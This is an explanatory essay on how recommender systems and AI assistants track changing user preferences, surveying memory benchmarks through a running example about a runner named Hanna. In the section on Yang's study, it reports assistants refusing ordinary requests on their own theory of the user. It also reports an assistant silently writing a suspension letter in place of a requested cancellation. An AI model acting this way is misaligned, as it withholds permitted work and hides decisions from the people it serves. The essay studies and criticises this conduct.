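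Guan and colleagues' offline results offer a little evidence that a better account of someone's long-term history may be most useful for predicting their more deliberate acts. The new system was better than the older one at ranking videos for each user by the chance of various acts. The improvement was 0.40% for finishing a video, 0.72% for likes, 1.47% for saving a video as a favourite and 3.63% for dislikes. Saving and disliking usually take more thought than letting a video run to the end.

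The pattern is not consistent, though. The gain for comments was only 0.43%, about the same as for finishing. When Guan and colleagues pooled all users instead of ranking videos separately for each one, predictions of likes improved by 0.09% and predictions of finishing by 0.29%. Predictions for some acts may also have improved more simply because the older system predicted those acts badly.

Offline tests also hide a person's last recorded act and give a method credit for predicting it, even though an earlier system often helped the person find that item. Koren notes that Netflix's own suggestions led to 60% of its rentals. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) argue that this kind of test rewards systems for repeating past patterns rather than for helping people find better things, or find them sooner.

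This could bias a comparison between long and short memory. Suppose Hanna's feed had a short memory last year and filled up with pranks whenever she watched a few. A system with a longer memory might have offered her a cookery series on those evenings. Her feed never showed her the series, so the log contains no click on it, and the test counts the recommendation as a mistake.

Researchers can correct for part of this with off-policy evaluation, which reweights the log to account for what the old system showed. If the old system showed a video to 10% of similar users and the new one would show it to 50%, they count each recorded click on it five times. But if the old system never showed the video, there are no clicks to count. Said and colleagues therefore conclude that the method can't judge good items that users never had a chance to see. They think collecting new judgements from users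 or experts is more promising, though this would be hard on a large scale.

A live test avoids the problem of unseen items, because people can respond to whatever the new system offers. But Hanna's prank evenings would still count as a success if the company judges the system by viewing time. The fall in dislikes on Douyin is better evidence that users benefited, because people press the dislike button on purpose, but someone who regrets an evening of pranks may not have pressed it for any of the videos.

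A company could instead choose the decay rate that best predicts answers to a survey question, such as Meta's about whether a video matches the user's interests. It would need to ask some time after the user watched the video, or the answers might reflect the same passing mood as the clicks. There would be too few answers to set a rate for each person, but the company could set one for each kind of content, with faster decay for news than for music.

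## How assistants handle preferences that have changed

A decay rate is of little use to an assistant, which may have only a sentence or two from a user on any subject. Suppose a user says in spring that she is training for a marathon, then mentions a knee operation in autumn. Giving both statements less weight as they age would miss that the operation makes the first statement a less reliable guide to what she wants now. To account for this, the assistant needs access to both statements when she next asks about exercise, and enough background knowledge to recognise that a knee operation can affect marathon training.

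### From a conversation to a memory

In most memory systems, a language model extracts what seems worth keeping from a conversation, and the system stores it as separate facts or notes, or as a running summary like ChatGPT's. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the stored material that seems relevant, and the language model uses it to write a reply.

A change of preference can get lost at any of these steps. Claude doesn't save health topics by default, so it would lose Hanna's operation at the first step. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that some systems overwrite or delete old entries in storage, so they can't distinguish a preference that has changed from one that the user has merely asked the assistant not to use. Others keep every entry, including contradictory ones, with nothing to show which is current.

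Retrieval often relies on similarity. The system turns the new request and each stored passage into lists of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists, and then picks the passages closest to the request. Older methods look for shared words and give more weight to rare ones. Suppose Hanna asks in November for a plan of next week's runs. Her spring message about marathon training matches well. Her autumn message, which said she was having knee surgery and asked what to pack for the hospital, doesn't mention running, so dozens of old messages about shoes, routes and blisters match better. The assistant then plans a long run, even though she is still recovering and can barely climb stairs.

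*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem using invented users whose preferences change after life events. For each question about a changed preference, a word-matching search retrieved the ten best-matching messages from the user's history. These included part of the conversation about the event only 18.5% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ten messages picked at random. When Claude Opus 4.5 had only the ten retrieved messages, its accuracy on these questions fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. Embedding searches, which compare numerical representations of text, did slightly worse still.

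### How often events change preferences

Li and colleagues wanted their invented users' preferences to change about as often as real people's do, so they followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In each of seven surveys, about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those. In the next survey, they said whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

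Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% counted as changing preferences, meaning that two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. The ratings that moved shifted by 3.64 points on average. The share of events depends heavily on how large a movement counts as a change.

| Smallest movement that counts | Share of events that changed preferences |
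|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

In the events that met the three-point standard, an average of 2.61 of the six ratings moved that far. Any given related preference therefore moved that far after about 8% of events (0.175 × 2.61 / 6), not counting events in which only one rating or all six moved that far. An assistant that discarded its notes on a subject after every piece of related news would mostly discard notes that were still true.

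These figures are rough. The calculation doesn't include a comparison with people whose planned events fell through, so some of the change may come from participants using the same scale differently on different days. Participants also chose preferences they thought the event might affect, which probably makes change look more common than it is for preferences in general. Nearly all of them were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Planned experiences may also affect preferences differently from an injury or a bereavement.

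### Questions with an outdated answer

The software behind HorizonBench sets out what an invented user wants and when that changes, then generates six months of matching conversations. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, close to the figure from the survey. Each change affects two to five related preferences at once. A short conversation mentions the event but not the new preferences, though some later conversations reflect them.

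One of these users runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a break-up in September, she likes her assistant to comfort her with stories. By November, several events, including a fire at the restaurant, have led her to prefer step-by-step plans. In December, the night before a radio debate, she asks for something to boost her confidence. One of the five possible replies is a vivid story about a lone advocate walking through the city at dawn, which would have suited her in September. The correct one gives her three things to do the next day.

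The benchmark has 4,245 questions like this, and about 59% of them concern a preference that has changed. The average history is as long as a 400-page book. Li and colleagues kept only the questions that five models all got wrong without seeing the history, so a model can score below the 20% expected from guessing.

The evaluation covered 25 models: eight from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and o3; nine versions of Gemini, up to 3.1 Pro; and eight versions of Claude, up to Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41.2% and GPT-5 scored 13.5%. Ten models scored below 20%.

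Changes in preference explain little of this failure, because the models did almost as badly on preferences that had stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 54.8% of the questions about unchanged preferences and 51.3% of those about changed ones. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average. They often couldn't work out from such a long history what the user had ever wanted.

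If the models' errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% would fall on the outdated one. The actual average was 29.2%, and every model was above 25%. However, the share depended on which model wrote the conversations. It was 38.2% for those written by o3, but 25.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote more than half of the questions. The tendency to choose the outdated reply therefore looks less general than the overall average suggests.

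A smaller test, with 200 questions and two newer models (GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon), gives better evidence. Li and colleagues shortened each history to the conversations that expressed the old preference, the conversation about the event, and any later conversations that reflected the new preference. In another version, they added a sentence in which the user said what had changed. They also told each model to write notes on the shortened history, recording any preference that had changed, and then answer from the notes alone.

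| What the model saw | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. The extra sentence spelling out the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. The gains were at least as large on the questions written by Gemini 3 Flash, where the 25 older models had not particularly favoured the outdated reply. A paraphrase that avoided the words for the new preference worked almost as well, so the gains didn't come merely from matching words. The models could often use a change once the user had stated it, but they were much worse at inferring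 it from the event.

Even a model that had just read the right conversations wrote notes that left out information it later needed. Assistants that store summaries may have the same problem, but Li and colleagues did not test the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

The gap between changed and unchanged preferences widened to 5.7 points in a version where users had last expressed the preference within the past two weeks, so the problem was not mainly that the statements were old.

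### A new flat and a broken leg

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that news can make an old memory wrong. It can replace the old fact directly, as when someone who lives in Seattle mentions setting up the electricity in a new flat in Portland. Or, as with Hanna's knee, it can concern something else and still affect the old fact. For example, if someone who cycles to work every day breaks a leg playing basketball, the plan for getting to work has to change, although nobody has mentioned the bicycle.

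STALE has 400 such scenarios, each hidden in up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated chat. Chao and colleagues tested each scenario with three kinds of prompt. The first was a direct question, such as whether the user still cycled to work. The second was a request that assumed the old fact was still true, such as one for a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third was an ordinary request that mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one, such as one for a plan for this week's commute.

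They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, MiniMax M2.5 and two sizes of Qwen3.5, all released by March 2026. They also tested five memory systems running on the older GPT-4o mini, along with their own prototype, CUPMem. The table gives the percentage of good responses, averaged over the two kinds of conflict.

| System | Direct question | Request with a false premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
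|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Knock-on effects were harder than direct replacements. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92% of direct questions correctly when new information replaced the old fact, but 69% when it had to work out a consequence. Requests with a false premise were the hardest for the ordinary models. The scoring of these requests may be a little harsh, since someone with a broken leg can still want their bicycle maintained, but the results show how easily a confident request can lead a model to rely on an outdated fact.

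LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems, often retrieved the new information but usually ranked the outdated memory first when answering direct questions. For direct questions and false premises, the 20 memories it retrieved included the new information 77.5% of the time. But for direct questions, it ranked the outdated memory first in 88.2% of cases and the new information first in only 5.2%. The problem began when LightMem stored the new information. It looked up the three most similar existing memories, which included the outdated one 60.5% of the time, but identified only 3.3% of those outdated memories as needing an update.

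CUPMem does more of its processing when it receives new information. It searches for old memories that the information might affect, including ones on other subjects, whereas a search made at the time of a request looks for memories that resemble the request. A language model then decides whether to keep each memory, mark it as outdated, replace it or mark it as uncertain. When Hanna mentioned her operation, such a system would check what it had stored about her exercise and travel. By the time she asked for a running plan, it would already have attached a warning to the marathon.

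The prototype raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, a large gain for a small, old model. It did worst on ordinary requests, which are most of what people ask, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on those without any memory system. Every scenario in STALE contains a real conflict, so the benchmark can't measure how often a system would treat a memory as outdated when it was still correct. That matters because, in the survey by Li and colleagues, most events left most related preferences roughly unchanged.

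Some of the conflicts are debatable too. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The expected conclusion is that the user has moved, but they could be on holiday.

### Old values that crowd out the current one

Models sometimes give outdated answers even when the user states every change outright. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of explicit updates to the same item and asked for its current value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was nearly perfect on long texts without updates but got worse as the number of updates increased. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right item, comparable to giving a user's earlier taste in food when asked for their current one.

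Larger models can handle more updates. With 256 old values in the text, GPT-4o answered 32 of 36 questions with an old one, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. Newer models did poorly on a harder test, in which Guo and colleagues gave them logs of 2,048 operations, such as moving parcels between slots in a warehouse, and asked about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Claude's responses hit the length limit. Both got all 40 right when they could read the final state directly. Few people revise their preferences thousands of times, so this result is more relevant to agents that keep track of a long project than to Hanna's exercise plans.

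The models still held the current value internally, even when they answered with an old one. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the current value from the internal state of two open models. When the models answered with an old value, the classifier gave the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama. When the researchers shuffled the labels as a check, that probability was between 3% and 7%.

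One explanation for this error uses a simplified model in which the chance of copying a value equals its share of the attention. Suppose the current value gets twice as much attention as each old one. With one old value in the text, the chance of picking the current value is 2/(2 + 1) = 67%. With four, it falls to 2/(2 + 4) = 33%, even though the current value still gets more attention than any single old one. In experiments on open models, shifting attention towards the current value corrected most of these errors. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 42% to 89% correct. But this required knowing in advance which value was current.

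The model erred especially often when an old value was repeated close to the question. Qwen2.5-7B then gave an old value 76% to 95% of the time, depending on the set-up. The rate was still about 26% when the repeated mention explicitly said that the value was out of date. A memory system that gives a model a list of former preferences may therefore make the model more likely to use one, even if the list labels them as former. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and Guo and colleagues say their tests don't estimate how often real assistants fail.

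### What a change in the record might mean

Finding the latest evidence and using it still leaves the question of what it means. Suppose that Hanna, after months of asking about running, asks her assistant for a week of swimming sessions. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Her preference has really changed, and she now likes swimming more than running.
- The context has changed. She likes running as much as ever but can't do it until her knee heals.
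- The request is noise. She felt like a swim that week, and it tells the assistant almost nothing about what she will want next month.
- Something has contaminated the record. Her sister may have used the account, or the assistant may have suggested swimming itself and then saved Hanna's polite agreement as a preference.

Under the first explanation, the assistant should replace the old preference. Under the second, it should suspend that preference until she recovers. Under the third, it should wait for more evidence, and under the fourth, it should ignore the request or remove it from her profile. A single swimming request fits all four explanations, so the assistant could not tell which is correct even from a perfect record of what she typed.

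The survey figures give a rough idea of how cautious an assistant should be. Suppose there is an 8% chance that an event has greatly changed a particular preference, and that a request for swimming is four times as likely from someone who has lost interest in running as from someone who hasn't. The odds of a real change are then 0.08/0.92 × 4 = 0.35, or a probability of about 26%. A knee operation probably justifies a higher starting figure than the average planned experience, but an assistant that deleted the marathon because of one request would take a considerable risk.

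Lu and colleagues designed their memory records to distinguish some of these possibilities. Each record contains a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope (the situations where it applies) and its status, which can be active, superseded or retracted. The record of an oat milk order can have the scope "this delivery only", so that it doesn't affect later shopping lists. The record of Hanna's marathon could stay active with a scope that excludes the months after her operation. The evidence field lets the assistant distinguish a taste she has stated ten times from one it guessed from a single purchase.

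A trained model writes these records from scratch for each request, and a second model answers from them. On 5,000 questions about users with changing preferences, a large Qwen model answered 53.7% correctly with these records and 48.9% with the best competing memory system. It got 56.9% right with the full history, but that took about 60 times as much text. The extra fields account for little of the improvement, since accuracy fell by only 1.3 points when Lu and colleagues trained the system to write plain notes without them. Training the first model to pick out what mattered for the request made a much bigger difference.

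Lu and colleagues also wrote short histories to test each field, with ten cases of each kind. In one, a user who has got into jasmine tea buys more as a birthday present for her sister, then asks for a suggestion for herself. The expected answer is to try something new, because a gift shows little about the buyer's own taste. Answering from the records, the Qwen model gave the expected answer in none of the ten gift cases, and a DeepSeek model in one. These scores overstate the failure, because the user had said earlier that she liked the tea, so recommending it was reasonable. Lu and colleagues accept that their answer key is strict. The ten cases involved different items, and in every one the records correctly noted that the purchase was a present.

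Qwen and DeepSeek usually failed to respect users' requests to stop using a preference. The records marked the preference as retracted in all ten cases, but Qwen respected this in only one and DeepSeek in two. Both models did well when a newer preference had replaced the old one, each handling nine out of ten cases correctly. They differed on preferences that applied only when the user was with a partner. When the user was alone, Qwen correctly set the preference aside in all ten cases, but DeepSeek did so in only two.

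Lu and colleagues point out that if an assistant deletes a withdrawn preference and keeps no record of the withdrawal, it may not recognise the preference when it comes up in other words. For example, after a user asks it to forget their love of modernist buildings, it could still recommend a glass-and-steel villa. Labelling the preference as withdrawn keeps that record, but it also leaves the old value in view, and some models are easily misled when an old value is repeated.

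### Whether invented histories exaggerate the failure

These tests rely mainly on simulated users, and hard tests may overstate how often assistants fail in normal use. The filter in HorizonBench, which only 4,245 of 45,006 candidate questions passed, certainly lowers the scores. When Li and colleagues let in questions that only three of the five filtering models had got wrong, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. But the gap in accuracy between changed and unchanged preferences stayed at about 2.5 points, so the filter does not seem to have caused it.

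The answers counted as correct may also be arbitrary, since a fire at a restaurant need not make its owner prefer step-by-step plans. Li and colleagues checked this on 60 questions. They showed three people the user's old preference and what the user had said about the event, then asked which of five preferences the user had now. A majority chose the intended preference for 86.7% of the questions, and all three chose it for 42 questions. On those 42, the 25 models averaged 29.9% accuracy with the full history. When the models saw only the relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on the 42 rose from 33.3% to 57.1%, and Gemini 4 Argon's rose from 76.2% to 83.3%.

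So ambiguous questions can't explain most of the failure. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, though, because the people saw only the relevant passages and chose from a list of preferences, whereas the models had to pick the reply that best fitted the preference. Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2%, so the newest models may already infer many of the changes that people find obvious.

The benchmarks are less realistic in how often things change and how people talk about it. More than half of the questions in HorizonBench concern a changed preference, and every scenario in STALE contains a conflict. STALE also leaves out conversations where the user says plainly that the old fact no longer holds. Real users often say this, and the test with the added sentence shows how much it helps. The assistant's task would have been much easier if Hanna had written "no running until spring, because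 of my knee". None of these studies measured how often people volunteer such information, so we can't infer from their scores how often an assistant gets someone's current wishes wrong in daily life. The conversations in HorizonBench are also unusual for a general assistant, with 26% on emotional support, 26% on storytelling and 22% on romance.

Records from real people are rarer. For *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 42 people log their meals, work, sleep, shopping and entertainment for 28 to 44 days and answer 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. In the resulting benchmark, JARVIS-Bench, models have to predict those answers from the logs. The benchmark shows how much a longer history helps, but it doesn't test changed preferences.

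With no information about the person, 54 models averaged 34.8%. Giving them the first 14 days of the log raised the average to 45.4%, and adding the rest, at least another 14 days, raised it to only 47.2%. GPT-6 Astra gained more than most from the later weeks, rising from 51.2% to 55.0%, while GPT-5 and two smaller models did worse with the full log than with the first two weeks alone.

About half of the entries in these logs are invented as well. A language model wrote them to fill gaps, using a summary of each participant's survey answers. When Zhang and colleagues removed them, Gemini 3 Pro's score with the full log fell from 49.1% to 38.1%, compared with 34.7% with no log. They conclude that the invented entries make the evidence denser rather than create it, but for this model most of the log's benefit came from entries based on the survey answers. The invented entries made this test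 easier, and people's real records may contain fewer clues to what they want than the histories in these benchmarks, which were designed to contain such evidence.

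## What an assistant should do when a user's history conflicts with a request

Before acting on a stored preference, an assistant has to work out whether it is still true and, if so, whether it should apply to the current request. Suppose Hanna loves very spicy food and her assistant has a note of this. The note should shape the answer if she asks what to order for herself, but not if she is sharing a dish with a friend who can't eat chilli. Her own taste is the same in both cases, so tracking changes in her preferences would not be enough to tell the assistant when to use the note.

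The conflict is sharper when the request contradicts the user's history. Suppose Hanna, after years of asking about running, tells her assistant to cancel her place in a marathon. People who rely on behaviour to judge what users want can argue that this instruction is her latest action, so the assistant should carry it out and use her history only for details she leaves open, such as which race she means. But a system that counts actions could also treat one instruction as noise because it conflicts with hundreds of earlier actions.

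Some people think the assistant should infer why the user is cancelling. If she is only discouraged after a bad day, her history may be better evidence of what she wants than her instruction is, which gives the assistant a reason to resist. Others think the assistant should take her at her word, or check with her if a mistake would be serious. This is harder when she has given conflicting instructions, for example if she once told the assistant not to let her drop out.

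### Assistants that resist a change of mind

Yang's *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) studies assistants that let their picture of a user override the user's current instruction without permission. Yang calls this "relational schema lock-in" and contrasts it with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, which gives too much weight to what the user says now. Lock-in gives too much weight to what the assistant has concluded about the user from the past, so training an assistant to push back more could reduce sycophancy but make lock-in worse.

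Yang collected 118 public reports from Reddit, Hacker News, app reviews and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, not all of which describe an assistant overriding the user. In one that does, a user asked for one more image prompt as a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused. Another assistant cited a user's remark about poor sleep when it refused an unrelated technical request. Some role-playing systems wrote the user's character as staying after the user had chosen to leave. These reports can show that overrides happen but not how often, because users chose what to post.

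Yang then tested six models in a scenario where an executive had removed a senior employee called Alex. Each model discussed the decision for ten rounds with a scripted user who stood by it, wavered or came to regret it. The user then asked for a text that went against the conversation. In the first two cases this was an offer to reinstate Alex, and in the third it was an announcement ruling out Alex's return. Yang ran each model 15 times with each of the three histories.

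In a separate test, each model helped a founder think through taking a company public. During the conversation, the founder decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board.

| Model | Texts about Alex written (of 45) | Of those, texts with unrequested changes | Board emails as asked / altered / withheld (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
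| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 | 9 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

Five of these models wrote the text all 130 times when they received the requests about Alex with no earlier conversation. With the conversation, Claude usually asked the user to explain or reconsider instead of writing the text, whichever way the user had changed direction. Kimi wrote the text more than half the time, but when it didn't, it usually refused outright, and nearly always when the user wanted Alex back. DeepSeek nearly always wrote something, but often added apologies or self-blame the user hadn't asked for. The altered board emails announced a pause or a delay instead of a decision to stay private.

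After each request about Alex, Yang's scripted user asked whether there was anything else to consider. In 268 of 270 cases, the model gave an opinion based on the earlier conversation. GPT-5.5 wrote every text and then gave such an opinion every time. The models differed much more in whether they acted on such an opinion without being asked than in whether they could form one.

The test is strict in one respect, because the user never said why they had changed their mind about Alex, and a human colleague might also ask what had happened before drafting the offer. Yang did not test whether giving a reason would have helped, or whether months of stored memory have the same effect as one long conversation.

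### Open resistance and silent substitution

Yang next ran an experiment with 360 people in the United States. Each managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with an assistant on a letter urging others to invest. When a leading investor pulled out later in the story, all the participants chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. Yang had randomly assigned them to six groups and scripted different replies from the assistant for each.

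| What the assistant did | Sent a letter | Sent the cancellation they asked for | Finally said they wanted only to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Asked if they wanted its view first | 60.7% | 60.7% | 57.4% |
| Openly resisted, citing the history | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Questioned the decision in general terms | 55.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Questioned it by citing their own earlier reason | 46.8% | 46.8% | 64.5% |
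| Wrote a suspension letter without saying so | 86.7% | 11.7% | 70.0% |

In the last group, 45 of the 60 people (75.0%) sent the suspension letter, which kept the investment pending. Eleven of those 45 later said they wanted to cancel. People could read the full letter, but they rated this assistant as questioning their decision about as little as the assistant that complied.

Yang treats open resistance and silent substitution differently because they interfere with different things. Open resistance made people less likely to act, but they could see it and repeat the instruction, and every letter they then sent said what they had asked for. Silent substitution barely changed the number of letters sent but changed the decisions in them, so a company that measured only task completion would miss the problem.

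Compliance may not have best served what people finally wanted. In the group whose assistant complied, 26 of 60 people ended up saying they wanted only to suspend. Seven people in that group sent no letter, so at least 19 sent a cancellation that didn't match their final answer. With substitution, between 11 and 18 people sent a letter that didn't match. The substituted letter may have changed people's minds, which would make substitution look better at matching their wishes. But even if it did match their final wishes slightly more often, the assistant had made the decision for them and hidden that from them.

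### True preferences that don't apply

Assistants also misapply history when the user hasn't changed direction. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 1,227 pairs of situations like Hanna's two meals. The model sees the user's preference in a list with 15 other memories. The preference and the request are the same in both situations, but the circumstances differ, so the preference should guide the answer in only one. An assistant that always followed the preference would therefore get every pair wrong.

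When the models chose from four replies, Claude Opus 5 did best, getting both situations right in 66.4% of pairs, and Grok 4.6 did worst, at 23.6%. When they wrote their own replies, which also had to suit the circumstances, they succeeded in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. In 71% to 92% of pairs, they used the preference in both situations.

In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee when picking from a list of replies, but when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later. The scoring counts the written reply as a failure, though someone who really drinks only one kind of coffee might welcome the advice. The scoring also excludes replies that gave an option for each situation without choosing between them, which some users would find helpful.

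Filtering preferences by relevance doesn't solve the problem, because a love of spicy food is relevant to both of Hanna's meals. Explicitly reminding GPT-6 Astra that a true preference may not apply raised its success with written replies from 17.9% to 26.8%. But when choosing from the list with this reminder, seven of the eight models used preferences less often in situations that called for them.

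Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, asked models to label whether a stored preference should dominate an answer, support it or play no part. Their test set, RPEval, has 953 cases. When the preference should have played no part, people gave the right label 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the models in PairPref are newer than these, but they show the same tendency to use whatever is in memory.

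Their remedy is to consider how the user would have worded the request if they had wanted the preference applied. Suppose someone who usually likes music with a strong beat asks for audio to help them sleep. To use invented numbers, the odds before the request are 4 to 1 that they want a strong beat. They would word the request this way 1% of the time if they wanted a beat and 40% of the time if they wanted something calm. The odds become 4 × 1/40, or 1 to 10, which is about a 9% probability that they want a beat. The actual method ranks possible intentions instead of calculating probabilities, and it fixed about 80% of the failures in Feng and colleagues' examples from a large commercial assistant.

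Some preferences apply in only one part of a person's life. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated four users over 99 sessions each. The users had preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as how much it explains and when it asks before acting, and some differed between work and personal life. Agents that kept a file of notes chose the right behaviour 59.2% of the time, compared with 49.6% for agents without memory.

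However, when a preference differed between the two contexts, these agents got it right in both only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% without memory. One user asked during a personal session to deal with one task at a time. The notes listed this as a general rule, and most of the agents then followed it at work, where the user wanted related tasks organised together. The comparison covers only 18 of these preferences, but agents given the correct setting directly got almost all of them right, so the main problem was the information supplied by memory.

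Even when a preference applies to a request, it may not justify leaving out something important. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models 100 everyday questions. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain and needs a warning about carbon monoxide. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to memory made every model more likely to leave out a critical point. The share of answers that did so rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Between 78% and 96% of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

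Short answers could still be safe. With the same line in memory, Gemini gave a 23-word answer that included the instruction to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house. The stored line also affected answers to questions that depend on the user's own priorities, such as whether to take a train or a plane. Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of these answers, compared with at most 3% for any model without the line.

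A passing remark could also lead the models to create such a problem. When a user mentioned in an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers, the models usually recorded this as a general trait. Critical omissions then rose by 3 to 14 percentage points, although part of the rise came from having had any earlier chat. Cahyono did not show that the omissions led to worse decisions. When a language model played the user, it made about as many uninformed plans with full answers as with most of the shortened ones, perhaps because it already had the missing information.

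Users don't seem to want their history in every answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past questions, written with and without their stored information. When the model had ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer that used memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9%. When the model was told to personalise as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had picked pairs in which memory made a large difference, so this doesn't show how people would judge typical answers. Automatic judges favoured memory much more often than the participants did, so a company that relied on automatic judges could make its assistant use history more than people like.

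### Rules people make for themselves

The argument for letting history count is strongest when the user expects to ask for the wrong thing. In the Greek story, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew block their ears and tie him to the mast, and he ordered them to ignore anything he said until the ship had passed, because obeying a request to untie him would have killed him.

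Ordinary people make smaller arrangements of this kind. Schelling, in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, describes people who put the alarm clock across the room or give a trusted friend authority over their eating or smoking. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) gives the example of someone who expects to overspend and puts money where it is hard to withdraw. In two-self models, the deliberate self is limiting what the impulsive self can do. Hanna might tell her assistant at noon not to find her any more videos after midnight, even if she asks.

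An assistant that always followed the latest instruction would be useless to a user who wanted to be held to an earlier one. One of the reports Yang collected came from a programmer who wanted to learn software design and had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted.

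Yang replies that the programmer had authorised the assistant to keep the rule. The assistant that diagnosed procrastination had no such permission and refused on the basis of its own theory about the user. On this view, Hanna's years of running don't entitle an assistant to refuse when she asks to cancel a marathon, however well they predict that she will regret it. She could have given the assistant that authority, but she did not do so just by running regularly.

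This distinction is persuasive, but it leaves some hard cases. The programmer had asked not to be given complete code but, as far as the report shows, hadn't said what should happen if they changed their mind. Another programmer with a deadline might have been furious. Ulysses was much clearer, because he said which later orders to ignore and when the arrangement would end. Few stored preferences are that specific, so an assistant that treats an ordinary note as a binding rule is still guessing what the user authorised.

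Even a clear rule may deserve only limited weight. Partisan Review (1984) reports Schelling's observation that law and society generally don't help people bind their later selves. Someone who overeats can't, for instance, arrange to be held at a weight-loss camp even if they later want to leave. Circumstances can also change in ways the person didn't foresee when making the rule. If Hanna is awake after midnight with a sick child and wants a video about fevers, her noon rule should not stop her.

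A rule can help even if the user can still break it later. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* gives an example in which a slightly larger reward at the final step keeps someone on course, because they continue at each earlier step if they expect to finish. If Hanna had agreed to it in advance, an assistant could similarly remind her of her rule and make her wait ten minutes.

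### Complying, flagging and asking

Without such a rule, the assistant could comply without checking. This is quick and leaves the decision with the user, but it also carries out the user's mistakes. If Hanna has confused two races and her cancellation is final, she would lose the place she wanted.

The assistant could instead ask first. A simple way to decide is to ask when:

chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

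Suppose losing the marathon place by mistake would cost Hanna £80, and the time and irritation of answering a question are as bad for her as losing 50p. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above about 0.6% (50p ÷ £80). If she asks for an unusual playlist that she can stop at once, a mistake would bother her no more than a question would, so the assistant should play it without asking.

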